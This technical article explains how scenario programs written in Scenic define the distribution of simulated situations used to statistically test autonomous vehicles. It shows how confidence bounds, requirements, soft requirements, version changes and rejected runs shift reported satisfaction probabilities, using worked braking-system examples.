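# Scenario programs as the input distribution for statistical testing of autonomous systems

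## Why a test result needs a distribution of situations

Statistical testing of an autonomous system means running the system many times in a simulator, counting the runs that meet a written requirement, and calculating from that count how likely the system is to meet it. Engineers use the method for self-driving cars, drones and aircraft collision avoidance. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that road and flight tests can be too dangerous during development and that mathematical proof often fails to scale to a whole vehicle. Each simulated run needs a situation, which for a self-driving car includes the road, the weather and other drivers. Testers increasingly generate these situations with a scenario program, whose random choices and constraints define a probability distribution over them. The calculated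 probability always refers to that distribution, so a system that passes under one distribution can fail under another.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show compliance through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

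### A braking component on a simulated highway

Suppose a company has designed an emergency braking system that brakes hard when the gap to the car in front closes too fast. To a tester, this system is a component, which is any part of an autonomous system examined as a unit, whether a single neural network, a controller or the entire car. The tester needs to know the system's inputs (camera images and the car's own speed) and its output (a braking command), and can treat everything in between as a black box.

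The requirement is a contract, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. Here the assumption might be that both cars drive forward in one lane at no more than 30 metres per second, and the guarantee that the gap between them never falls below 2 metres. In the verification tool *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a run satisfies the contract when the assumption implies the guarantee. A run in which the lead car reverses therefore satisfies the contract even if the cars collide, because the contract requires nothing of the component when the assumption is false.

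A simulator is software that computes how the highway and everything on it change in response to the component's commands. Each run starts from a scene, which is one concrete configuration of objects and conditions, such as the lead car 40 metres ahead, both cars at 25 metres per second, and light rain. The component reads the scene and issues a command, and the simulator computes the next state, usually with some randomness, such as whether the lead driver brakes. This repeats with each new state until a stopping condition is met, say after 20 seconds. The step-by-step record of the run is called a trace. Because a trace is finite, a program can check it against the contract and return pass or fail. Vin and colleagues add that a guarantee from such checks holds only for the simulated system, and they leave the differences between simulator and road to future work.

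The company will also have declared an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions of weather, geography, time of day and road type. The braking component's domain might be motorways, day or night, dry or raining, at up to 30 metres per second. BSI uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions a system may meet once deployed. These can lie outside the design domain, as a snowstorm on the motorway would here.

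### From a count of passes to a probability

Vin and colleagues illustrate their tool with an imagined emergency-braking regulation under which the vehicle must never come within x metres of the car in front "in at least y% of cases with z confidence". The percentage y is a threshold for the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a trace satisfies the contract. This probability is undefined until someone specifies the cases and how often each occurs.

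Write D(e) for the probability of starting in scene e, and q(e) for the chance that a run from that scene satisfies the contract. The satisfaction probability is then

P = Σ D(e) · q(e),

with the sum taken over all scenes (an integral when quantities such as distance vary continuously). The chance q(e) usually lies strictly between 0 and 1, because sensors are noisy and other drivers unpredictable. It reflects the component, the simulator and the assumed behaviour of those drivers. D describes the traffic and weather in which the component starts out, and a better brake leaves it unchanged. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure in the same way, as an average under a model of disturbances in the environment, and say that the model comes from expert knowledge or from data.

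Nobody can compute this sum directly for a realistic simulator. Statistical model checking estimates it from a finite sample. The tester draws n scenes independently from D, runs each one, and counts the k traces that pass. Each run passes with probability P, like a biased coin landing heads. A regulator wants to use the count to get a lower bound that P very probably exceeds.

The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound gives a lower limit on P, the probability that a run passes. For a chosen confidence c, it is the value of P at which k or more passes in n runs would have a probability of exactly 1 − c. Any smaller P would make so good a result less likely. When every run passes, the bound solves Pⁿ = 1 − c, because Pⁿ is the probability of n passes in a row, which gives P = (1 − c)^(1/n). Vin and colleagues simulated a drone flying along a wall in wind for eight hours. All 1,752 runs satisfied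 the contract, and since 0.001^(1/1752) = 0.9961, the satisfaction probability is at least 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. The confidence level describes the procedure. If many testers repeated it with fresh samples, at least 99.9% of them would report a bound at or below the true value.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but weaker bound, under which the observed pass rate exceeds P by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting that probability to 0.001 for 1,752 runs gives ε = 0.044, so a perfect record supports only the claim that P is at least 95.6%. The drone would need about 223,000 consecutive passes to reach 99.61% with this bound. The bound is weaker because it must also hold for pass rates near one half, where chance variation is largest, and it does not tighten when the rate is close to 1.

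Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compared how many runs Hoeffding's inequality (also called the Okamoto bound in this setting) and Clopper-Pearson need for a two-sided estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445 runs, while Clopper-Pearson needs 9,701 in the worst case. They recommend Clopper-Pearson and warn against the interval most textbooks teach, which approximates the count by a bell curve and, for some values of P, misses the true value more often than its stated confidence level allows. For the drone, with no failures in the sample, the estimated spread is zero, so the textbook interval would put the satisfaction probability at exactly 100%.

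### Why the number of runs should be fixed first

Both bounds assume that the tester chose n without looking at the results. A tester who instead recomputes the bound after every run, and stops once it clears the requirement, will get a false bound more often than the stated confidence allows. Suppose a component's true satisfaction probability is exactly 99%, and the tester stops as soon as the 99.9% Clopper-Pearson bound rises above 99%. The tester can first stop after 688 straight passes, which happen by luck about 0.10% of the time and so use up almost all of the 0.1% allowance for error. A tester who has seen one failure by then can continue and stop at 920 runs if no other failure occurs. That second chance raises the probability of a false bound to about 0.17%, and later chances raise it further.

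Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, liken the practice to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". They show that a tester who continues long enough is certain to reach a point where an ordinary interval excludes the true value. They find this mistake in most earlier papers on their own problem, where it invalidates the proofs of correctness. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers. In ten of the tools, the user sets a precision and the tool calculates the number of runs. Only two of the ten used a sound method, and both rely on the Okamoto bound, which gives the number of runs before the first one starts.

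ScenicProver avoids this problem by fixing the number of tests in advance, either directly or from a time budget. A tester who wants to check results as they arrive can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, however long the series runs. Kueffner and colleagues present several for settings where the tester can gather more samples on demand and simulating the system usually takes a lot of computation.

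### The same brakes in dry weather and in rain

None of this statistical care touches D. Suppose the braking component satisfies its contract in 99.9% of dry runs and 95% of rainy ones, and let r be the share of runs with rain. The satisfaction probability is

P = 0.999 (1 − r) + 0.95 r = 0.999 − 0.049 r.

The component scores 99.66% with rain in 5% of runs and 97.45% with rain in 50%. A regulator who requires 99% will accept the same brakes if r is below about 18.4% and reject them if it is higher. Two laboratories could each run a million simulations, one with rain in 5% of runs and the other with rain in 50%, and publish opposite verdicts with tiny margins of error. Both would be right about the distribution they sampled. More runs reduce the uncertainty about P for a given D, but we can't learn from them how often it rains where the car will be sold. We need the deployment distribution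 for that, which is the distribution of situations the system meets in real use.

The wording of the contract also affects the score. If the company adds "the road is dry" to the assumption, every rainy run satisfies the contract automatically. At 50% rain, the score rises from 97.45% to 99.95%, and more rain now increases it.

Measured results can vary far more than in this invented case. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) tested one neural driving policy on seven road layouts in the MetaDrive driving simulator. One requirement forbids the car to stay below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive steps. With 1,000 traces per layout, the policy met this requirement 38.2% of the time on a five-part route of curves, intersections and a straight, and 98.0% of the time on a straight followed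 by a random choice of curve, intersection or roundabout.

The layout alone cannot account for that spread. Pomalapally and colleagues calculate the score of a random choice as the weighted average of its branches' scores, as in the rain example. A straight followed by an intersection scored only 67.5% when they tested it separately. If that were one of three equally likely branches, the random-choice route could not have scored above about 89%, even with perfect results on the other two. The tests presumably also differed in something that a list of road types does not record, perhaps the road geometry or the starting speeds.

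### Questions that need no distribution

Falsification, the search for a single run that violates the contract, does not need D. One collision in heavy rain violates the contract whether such rain falls daily or once a decade, so the search depends only on which situations are possible. A search tool can draw its tests from whatever distribution finds failures fastest, so the share of failures among its tests does not estimate the failure rate in use. If a search of the braking component concentrated on rain, 5% of its runs would fail, which is the right figure only for a place where it always rains. Vin and colleagues make the same distinction between falsification tools and their own, because a search can find counterexamples but gives no probability under a specific model of the environment. Corso and colleagues describe an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure, which does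 require a distribution because without one no failure is more likely than another.

A valid proof also does not depend on how often each situation occurs, because it shows that every possible trace satisfies the contract. The satisfaction probability is therefore 1 under any distribution of scenes. But a proof requires a mathematical model of the component and of whatever parts of its surroundings the contract mentions. Engineers can often write one for a simple controller, but they generally cannot for a large neural network that reads camera images, so they have to estimate the satisfaction probability instead.

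### A test, a range and a distribution

Descriptions of test situations vary in detail and are easily confused. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) uses "scene" for a snapshot and "scenario" for a development over time. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a gap of 40 metres, both cars at 25 metres per second, and rain, so running it tests only that case. A logical scenario gives ranges instead, such as speeds from 10 to 30 metres per second and weather either dry or wet. The definition in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) makes probability distributions over those ranges optional, so a logical scenario can be complete by that definition and still leave the satisfaction probability undefined. An operational design domain can also leave it undefined, since "dry or raining" fits both the laboratory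 with 5% rain and the one with 50%.

Treating all values in a range as equally likely when the distribution is unknown is itself an assumption, and it can change the test result. For the weather, it means rain in half of all runs, and the braking component fails its 99% requirement. For speed, the distribution also depends on which quantity the tester treats this way. If every speed between 10 and 30 metres per second is equally likely, half the runs start below 20. A tester could just as reasonably make every braking distance in the corresponding range equally likely. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, only 37.5% of runs would then start below 20 metres per second, so the second test would contain more fast cars over the same range of speeds.

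A full distribution removes the ambiguity by specifying how probable each value is and how the values depend on one another, for instance whether drivers slow down in rain. A scenario program, written in a language such as Scenic, can express this distribution in a form that a computer can sample. Any probability in the program that someone assigned before testing, such as the chance of rain or of a given gap between cars, is a prior.

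## How a scenario program defines a distribution

Placing a dozen cars on a map uniformly at random would produce scenes in which some cars face sideways and others overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) is a programming language in which the tester instead describes sensible scenes and how they may vary. The first version covered only the objects and their initial properties. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) extended the language to cover what drivers and pedestrians do afterwards.

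Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, so an expression can return a random value. Each execution of a program makes random choices and produces one scene. The probability of an execution is the product of the probabilities of its choices (or of their densities, for continuous values such as distance). Constraints in the program rule out some executions. Scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one gives the program distribution.

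### A program for the braking test

This program sets up the emergency braking test on a highway:

```
param map = localPath('highway.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

wet = Discrete({0: 0.8, 1: 0.2})
param rain = wet
v = Range(5, 25)
gap = Range(5, 45)

behavior LeadDriver(cruise):
    delay = Range(2, 10)
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=cruise) for delay seconds
    while True:
        strength = Range(0.5, 1)
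        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(strength)

ego = new Car with speed v
lead = new Car ahead of ego by gap,
    with speed v,
    with behavior LeadDriver(v)

require gap >= v
```

The opening lines load a map and a driving library that defines roads, cars and common manoeuvres. `ego` is Scenic's name for the reference object, here the car with the braking component, and `lead` is the car in front. `wet` is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. `param` passes it to the simulator, whose interface must convert it into rain. `v` is a speed in metres per second and `gap` is a distance in metres. The last line requires one second of headway, so a car at 20 metres per second needs a gap of at least 20 metres.

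The program does not specify where on the highway the test takes place. In Scenic's tutorial, the class `Car` has a default position, a uniformly random point on the road, and a default heading, the direction of traffic at that point. The default width and length depend on the car's model, which is also random. Anyone who writes `new Car` therefore adopts several distributions that the library's developers chose. Because the default position is uniform over the road, a three-kilometre road gets, on average, three times as many tests as a one-kilometre road of the same width, regardless of traffic.

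Scenic's *Distributions Reference* lists six built-in distributions. `Range` makes all real numbers in an interval equally likely, and `DiscreteRange` does the same for integers. `Uniform` makes all values in a list equally likely, and `Discrete` gives each value a weight. `Normal` is a bell curve, and `TruncatedNormal` is a bell curve cut off at chosen limits. Users can add their own distributions by writing a function that returns a random sample, for example from a table of recorded gaps between cars.

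### Shared and independent values

Both cars start at the same speed because both use `v`, which Scenic draws once per scene. Writing `Range(5, 25)` separately for each car would give two independent speeds, and the lead car would start out faster in half of the drawn scenes. Fremont and colleagues illustrate the rule with `x = Range(0, 1)` and `y = (x, x)`. The point `y` always lies on the diagonal of the unit square because both coordinates are the same draw. Writing `resample(x)` gives a fresh draw from the same distribution. Scenic evaluates a class's default values anew for every object, so three cars with a random default position get three different positions.

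Features that share no random value are independent until a constraint links them. Leaving the headway rule aside for a moment, it rains in 20% of scenes at every speed, so 5% of scenes combine rain with a speed above 20 metres per second. If real drivers slow down in rain, the author has to write that into the program. An `if` statement will not do it, because Scenic forbids branching on a random value outside a behaviour, a restriction that makes sampling more efficient. But one random value can set the limits of another:

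`v = Range(5, 25 - 5 * wet)`

It still rains in 20% of scenes, but never when the car is travelling faster than 20 metres per second. A component that fails only in rain above that speed would pass in 95% of scenes if rain and speed were drawn independently, but in 100% with this line.

A program can also vary one fixed scene, perhaps a recorded one. The statement `mutate lead` adds Gaussian noise to the lead car's position and heading, with default standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees, and `mutate lead by 2` doubles both. The noise moves the car but doesn't change the variable `gap`, so the requirement `gap >= v` can hold even when the cars are closer together than the requirement was meant to allow.

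A requirement on the measured distance between the cars would prevent this if Scenic checks it after adding the noise. The main text of Fremont and colleagues' paper describes that order, and according to the tutorial, mutation respects all requirements. Under the formal rules in the paper's appendix, however, Scenic evaluates a user-written requirement when execution reaches it, adds the noise at the end, and then checks only the built-in requirements.

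### What the other drivers do

Executing the program produces a policy as well as a scene. The policy takes the history of the run and returns the next actions of the other agents, such as a brake setting for the lead car. Fremont and colleagues point out that a program does not define trajectories, because only the simulator can compute how far a braking car travels. In the formula P = Σ D(e) · q(e) from the previous section, D is the program's distribution over scenes, and the policy affects q(e), the chance that a run from scene e satisfies the contract.

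Scenic makes the random choices inside a behaviour while the simulation runs, and how often it makes each one depends on where the choice appears in the code. In `LeadDriver`, it draws `delay` once, when the behaviour starts, but it draws `strength` at every time step of the braking, because that line is inside the loop. With steps of 0.1 seconds, two seconds of braking contain 20 draws between 0.5 and 1, and their average exceeds 0.9 in fewer than one run in 100,000. Moving the line above the loop, with the same interval, gives each driver a single strength throughout the braking, and 20% of drivers then brake harder than 0.9.

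Fremont and colleagues use both kinds of draw to model a driver who brakes for pedestrians. The program draws the driver's reaction distance once, between 4 and 7 metres, and keeps it for the whole run. It redraws the braking strength at each step, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which adds jitter without changing the driver's style.

Behaviours can also respond to the car under test. In another of their examples, a car waits until `ego` is within 15 metres, then follows its lane. A component that always stops 20 metres away would never trigger this behaviour, while one that always comes within 15 metres would trigger it in every run. Two components tested with the same program can therefore face different situations, even if they start from identical scenes. The program determines how other drivers respond, but the component partly determines how often each response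 occurs.

### Combining scenarios

Larger tests combine smaller scenarios. According to Scenic's *Composing Scenarios*, the statement `do A(), B()` runs two scenarios at once, for instance to put two parked cars on the same street. Writing `do A() for 30 seconds` and then `do B() for 30 seconds` on the next line runs them in sequence. If A had no time limit or other end condition, it would run forever and B would never begin.

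An author who wants variety can leave the choice to chance:

`do choose {RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1, ParkedCar: 1}`

The numbers are weights, so the red-light runner has probability 1/2 when every scenario is possible. Each scenario can have a precondition. A parked car needs a road with a shoulder, and a driver can run a red light only at an intersection. When Scenic reaches the statement, it checks the preconditions, drops the scenarios that fail, and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to their weights. If the road has no shoulder but the other scenarios are possible, the red-light runner's probability rises to 2/3.

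| Location | Red-light runner | Jaywalker | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, shoulder | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Intersection, no shoulder | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| No intersection, shoulder | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mix of tests therefore depends on the map. Suppose 10% of runs reach the statement at an intersection and, independently, 60% reach it on a road with a shoulder. The red-light runner then appears in only 5.7% of runs, although it has half the total weight, and the jaywalker appears in 65.8%. Running the same program on a city map could make the red-light runner more common than the jaywalker.

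The author could instead pick a scenario with the same weights before looking at the location, and run it even if its precondition fails, in which case Scenic rejects the entire simulation. On the same map, 45% of simulations would pass this check, and the red-light runner would make up 11.1% of those that pass. The share of runs at intersections would rise from 10% to 20%, because simulations elsewhere fail the check more often.

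`do shuffle` runs all the listed scenarios in a random order. It picks each one from the remaining scenarios whose preconditions hold, and rejects the simulation if none of them can run. Pass rates under `do shuffle` are not comparable with those under `do choose`, because the component must handle every event in a single run. If it handled each of three events 99% of the time, independently, it would pass 99% of runs with `do choose` and 97% with `do shuffle`.

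### How a requirement changes the other numbers

The `require` statement looks like a filter that removes a few unwanted scenes. Mathematically it is conditioning. Let D₀(e) be the probability of scene e before the requirement applies, and let Z be the probability that a random draw meets the requirement. Then

D(e) = D₀(e) / Z

for every scene that meets it, and D(e) = 0 for every other scene. Division by Z makes the probabilities add to one again. Fremont and colleagues give the simplest case: if `x` is uniform between 0 and 1, adding `require x > 0.5` makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1.

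The effect is less obvious when a requirement links two quantities, as the headway rule in the braking program does. At speed v, only gaps from v to 45 metres survive out of the full range from 5 to 45, which is a fraction (45 − v)/40 of the draws. All draws survive at 5 metres per second but only half do at 25, and the average over all speeds is 75%. After division by 0.75, the probability density of speed is no longer a constant 1/20. It is

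(45 − v) / 600,

which makes the slowest speed twice as likely as the fastest. The share of cars above 20 metres per second falls from 25% to 18.75%. The average gap rises from 25 to 29.4 metres. Nobody wrote a new speed prior, and the line `v = Range(5, 25)` still stands in the program, but it no longer describes the speeds in the test.

Writing `gap = Range(v, 45)` would guarantee the same headway without a requirement. This version allows the same scenes and, at any given speed, gives the same distribution of gaps, uniform from v to 45 metres. But every draw is valid, so Scenic discards nothing and 25% of cars still travel above 20 metres per second.

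The choice between these two lines can change the result of the test. Suppose the braking component satisfies its contract in 99.9% of runs at speeds up to 20 metres per second and in 96% of faster runs, regardless of the gap. It scores 99.17% under the program with `require` and 98.93% under the program with `Range(v, 45)`, so a regulator who demands 99% would accept it under `require` and reject it under `Range(v, 45)`. `Range(v, 45)` is suitable for modelling drivers who settle on a speed and then leave enough room. `require` is suitable when a tester starts with a given mix of traffic and excludes the cars that follow too closely, which are more often the fast ones. We would need data on real traffic to tell which program is closer to the deployment distribution.

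Scenic's tutorial has a more realistic example, in which another car is 20 to 40 metres ahead of `ego` and faces roughly towards it. The program places `ego` uniformly over all roads and adds `require car2 can see ego`. Because no car properly faces `ego` on a one-way road, the requirement removes those roads from the test. The tutorial presents this as a convenience, since the user doesn't have to work out which positions are possible. That is reasonable for producing training images of oncoming cars, but it matters for a satisfaction probability, because a requirement on the other car has changed where the tested car drives.

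### Requirements that nobody writes

Scenic also has built-in requirements. In the version Fremont and colleagues describe, every object must lie inside the workspace (the region available to the scenario), must not overlap any other object, and must be visible from `ego`. Users can switch off the overlap and visibility checks for individual objects. The built-in requirements condition the distribution in the same way as those written in the program.

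Suppose a Scenic program places a vehicle in a 20-metre parking bay. It chooses a 5-metre car or a 12-metre bus with equal probability and draws the position of the vehicle's centre uniformly along the bay. The car fits if its centre is in the middle 15 metres, and the bus fits if its centre is in the middle 8. Scenic keeps only the samples in which the vehicle fits, which are 75% of the cars and 40% of the buses, so the buses' share of the test falls from 50% to about 35%.

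The braking program has a similar weakness. The phrase `ahead of ego by gap` places the lead car in a straight line from `ego`. On a bend, a large gap would put it off the road, and Scenic would reject the scene. The test would underrepresent bends, and the scenes on bends would have mostly short gaps. The 75% and 18.75% calculated above hold only on a straight highway where the lead car always fits before the end of the map.

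### How Scenic finds valid scenes

Scenic's *Scene Generation* describes the method as rejection sampling. The tool draws all the random values, checks the requirements, and draws again if any of them fails. Discarding invalid scenes does not change how often one valid scene occurs relative to another. The method can be slow, because when a fraction Z of draws is valid, the tool needs 1/Z attempts on average. The headway program on a straight highway needs 1.33 attempts, and a program with a requirement that only one draw in a thousand meets needs 1,000. Scenic's `generate` function raises an error after 2,000 attempts unless the user sets another limit. With one valid draw in a thousand, that would happen in 13.5% of calls.

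Scenic wastes fewer draws by removing some impossible positions before it starts sampling, a step known as pruning. A car at least 2 metres wide cannot have its centre within 1 metre of the edge of the road, so on a road 7 metres wide Scenic needs to consider only the middle 5 metres. A car that has to reach an intersection within 20 seconds, at no more than 30 metres per second, cannot start more than 600 metres away.

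Fremont and colleagues describe two more techniques for cars that face along the road. If a scenario needs two nearby cars at a certain angle to each other, Scenic can ignore roads that have no other road nearby at a suitable angle. If it needs several cars side by side, Scenic can ignore a road that is too narrow for the group, except where another road is near enough to hold some of the cars.

These techniques remove only positions that would have failed the requirements anyway, so they reduce the number of attempts without changing the distribution. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, every reasonable scenario needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds, and pruning could cut that number by a factor of three or more.

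### Requirements that apply only part of the time

A soft requirement, written `require[p] B`, is meant to make condition B hold with probability at least p. Fremont and colleagues define it as an ordinary requirement that applies with probability p and otherwise has no effect. They suggest using it to ensure that at least 90% of training images show a car driving on the right-hand side of the road.

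This definition leaves open what happens to the coin after a rejection. Let q be the probability of B without the soft requirement. If Scenic flips the coin again for every new attempt, an attempt survives in two ways. Either the coin enforces B and B holds, which has probability pq, or the coin does not enforce B, which has probability 1 − p. B holds in a fraction q of all attempts, and every one of those survives. Among the surviving scenes, then,

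P(B) = q / (pq + 1 − p).

If Scenic instead flips the coin once and keeps the result until it finds a valid scene, B is certain whenever the coin enforces it and has probability q otherwise, so

P(B) = p + (1 − p)q.

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, a new flip after each rejection gives 0.33 and a single flip per scene gives 0.6.

| p | q | P(B), new flip after each rejection | P(B), one flip per scene |
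|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Flipping the coin again on each attempt gives lower values because attempts are rejected more often when the coin enforces B. If B is rare, such an attempt will probably fail, and the coin may not enforce B on the next one. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the coin enforced B in only one sixth of the accepted scenes.

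The formal semantics in Fremont and colleagues' appendix imply a new coin flip each time. They include the flip among the random choices in an execution, discard every execution that violates a requirement, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Fremont and colleagues write that the rule "clearly ensures" that the condition holds with probability at least p, but under their definitions this is true only when q is at least p/(1 + p). The condition must therefore already hold in at least a third of scenes when p = 0.5, and in at least about 47% when p = 0.9.

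Scenic's software handles soft requirements differently from its published semantics. In the source code, each requirement stores its probability p, but the function that checks a scene evaluates only the condition. According to the documentation on scene generation, Scenic first randomly decides which of the user's requirements to enforce, then draws the random values and checks them. If it rejects the scene, it draws new values but keeps the same decision about which requirements to enforce. P(B) is therefore 0.6 in the example and never falls below p. The software and the published semantics give a program with a soft requirement different distributions, and the promised guarantee holds only for the software.

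Even with the tool, a user can lose the guarantee by accident. Suppose p is 0.5 and only one draw in 2,000 satisfies B. When the coin flip enforces B, `generate` has a 37% chance of reaching its limit of 2,000 attempts and raising an error. If a script catches the error and calls `generate` again, the new call flips the coin again. Over many scenes, B would then hold in about 39% of scenes instead of at least 50%.

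The actual probability of B also differs from p. To make B hold in half of the scenes when q = 0.2, the author would have to write `require[0.375]`, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The author can estimate q by sampling the program without the soft requirement. If B concerns a single feature such as rain, a weighted `Discrete` draw is simpler, as long as no other requirement changes the weights.

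### What changed in Scenic 3

According to Scenic's release notes, version 3 introduced three-dimensional geometry and precise object shapes. Earlier versions worked on a flat plane and used a box around each object to check for collisions. Version 3 also traces rays between objects to detect when one hides another. Authors now have to write `new Car` instead of `Car`.

Some of the changes alter the distribution of an existing program even if its author updates only the syntax. Version 3 no longer requires objects to be visible from `ego`. If two cars are placed at random on a straight road 2 kilometres long, with a viewing distance of 50 metres, the second car is in view in every scene under the old rule but in only about 5% of scenes under the new one. The two sets of scenes would test a perception component on almost unrelated tasks. A library can restore the old rule for its own objects,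 as the `Car` class in the tutorial does. Version 3 also checks that the whole of an object lies inside its region, where earlier versions checked only the corners. A published satisfaction probability should therefore include the exact version number. In mid-2026, the version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was 3.1.1.

Command-line settings can also change the distribution without changing the program's text. The `--param` option replaces a global parameter, including the map, and a different map changes both the starting positions and the realised weights of `do choose`. Replacing `rain` in the braking program has a less visible effect. With the version of `v` that slows drivers down in the wet, setting `rain` to 1 would make the road wet in every run, but the speeds would still depend on `wet`, which is 1 in only 20% of draws, so most drivers would travel through the rain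 at dry-weather speeds. Scenic's documentation warns that the `conditionOn` function, which fixes chosen objects or parameters from a script, changes the distribution and does not check whether the result still matches the original.

Version 3 also extends `require` to any property in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "the lead car brakes before `ego` changes lane". Scenic cannot check such a property from the starting scene alone, so it may have to reject a simulation partway through.

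## Which simulated runs are counted

Scenic applies a requirement on scenes before the component under test does anything, so the requirement removes the same share of draws whether the component is good or bad. With a requirement on the rest of the run, Scenic can reject a simulation after the component has started driving, and the component's decisions may have caused the rejection. Such a requirement can therefore remove more runs for one component than for another, and the removed runs are left out of the score.

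### Requirements that Scenic checks during a run

According to Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios*, the tool checks the requirements on the run at each time step, computes every agent's next actions, sends them to the simulator and reads back the new state of the road. It can reject the run at several points in this cycle. The examples in the table come from Scenic's tutorial *Dynamic Scenarios*.

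| Construct | Scenic rejects the run if | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| `require always` | the condition is false at any step | `ego` never sees two particular cars at once |
| `require eventually` | the condition has not come true by the end | `ego` enters an intersection |
| Precondition | the condition is false when a behaviour starts | a merging car is not yet in its new lane |
| Invariant | the condition is false when a behaviour starts or resumes | a lane-following car is on the road |
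| Monitor | a check in a function that runs alongside the scenario fails | a car spends at most 100 steps in an intersection |

The component runs in this cycle as the behaviour of `ego`. The template in ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems*, a guide to finding failures with Scenic programs, calls the controller at every time step and applies its steering and braking to the car. Any condition that mentions `ego`, or a car that `ego` can hit, block or delay, therefore depends on the component.

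Scenic also checks requirements before it checks whether a run should end. If a collision is supposed to end the run but also makes a requirement false in the same step, Scenic rejects the run, and the collision never appears in the results.

### How a rejection can hide a failure

Suppose the contract for a self-driving car requires it to stay on the road and keep at least 2 metres from the car in front. The tester adds `require always ego in road` to the program, intending only to keep the test on the road. Two cars each violate the contract in 60 of 1,000 runs. Car A gets too close in all 60. Car B gets too close in 20 and swerves off the road in the other 40, so Scenic rejects those 40 runs.

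Car A scores 940 out of 1,000, or 94.0%. Car B scores 940 out of 960, or 97.9%, because the runs in which it drove off the road are not counted.

Write S for the event that a run satisfies the contract and K for the event that Scenic keeps the run. A tester who counts only the kept runs estimates

P(S | K) = P(S and K) / P(K).

Requirements on scenes have the same form, with Z in place of P(K), but Z depends only on the program. P(K) is 1 for car A and 0.96 for car B, so their scores refer to different distributions. In the extreme case, if an author writes the whole guarantee as a `require always` statement, every component that ever passes scores 100%.

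A condition can exclude the tested car's failures without mentioning that car. The tutorial's lane-following behaviour has the invariant that the car it controls is on the road. If the emergency brake fails and `ego` pushes the lead car off the road while the lead car is still following its lane, this invariant becomes false and Scenic rejects the run. The results would then omit the most violent collisions but keep milder ones.

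The tutorial shows how the behaviour can prevent this by catching the violation and steering the car back onto the road, so the run is not discarded. Scenic also has an option, `raiseGuardViolations`, that turns a broken precondition or invariant into an error that the test script can record.

A `require eventually` statement tends to remove slow runs because each run has a time limit. An author may require `ego` to enter an intersection only to exclude starting points on roads that never reach one, but the requirement also excludes runs in which the car hesitates too long to arrive in time. In Scenic's source code, a condition that has not yet come true does not cause the run to be rejected while it is in progress, but it counts as false when the run ends.

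A component might reach the intersection after 15 seconds in light traffic and 30 seconds in heavy traffic. If heavy traffic makes up 30% of the test, and the component passes 99.8% of runs in light traffic and 97% in heavy traffic, it scores 98.96% with a 40-second limit. With a 20-second limit, Scenic rejects every run in heavy traffic and the score rises to 99.8%.

The author can avoid these effects by moving the condition from the program to the contract. A run in which the car leaves the road then counts as a failure if staying on the road is part of the guarantee, and as a pass if it is part of the assumption. The condition removes the run from the count only when it is a requirement in the program. Anything the component itself is supposed to do belongs in the guarantee.

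### The rejected runs in a braking test

A published log shows how much the treatment of rejected runs can matter. Vin and colleagues tested the distance sensing of an emergency braking system in simulation for eight hours. The contract required the estimated distance to stay within 0.1 metres of the true distance whenever another car was in front. Of 4,153 runs, 3,374 satisfied the contract, 220 violated it, and the log lists the remaining 559 as rejected.

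The mean score in the log is 93.88%, or 3,374 out of 3,594, so it leaves out the rejected runs. The lower bound of 92.55%, at 99.9% confidence, also matches a Clopper-Pearson bound for 3,594 runs. The table shows the results of other ways of treating the rejected runs.

| Treatment of the 559 rejected runs | Passes / runs | Score | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3,374 / 3,594 | 93.88% | 92.55% |
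| Counted as failures | 3,374 / 4,153 | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Counted as passes | 3,933 / 4,153 | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The scores differ by up to 13.5 percentage points, about ten times the distance between the reported score and its lower bound. More runs would shrink the statistical margin but not this difference, as long as Scenic kept rejecting the same share.

Vin and colleagues do not define "rejected", but the 559 rejected runs probably broke a requirement partway through, since Scenic normally replaces invalid scenes before a simulation starts. They could also include technical errors in the simulator. They cannot be runs that broke the contract's assumption, because the log lists those separately and this contract had no assumption.

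Whether excluding the 559 runs biases the score depends on why they ended. If they ended because, for example, the lead car drove off the edge of the map, and this had nothing to do with the sensors, excluding them is harmless. If a wrong distance made the car brake late and the late braking broke a requirement, the excluded runs contain more than their share of sensor failures and 93.88% is too high. The counts fit both explanations, so the log shows only that between 81.2% and 94.7% of all 4,153 runs would have satisfied the contract.

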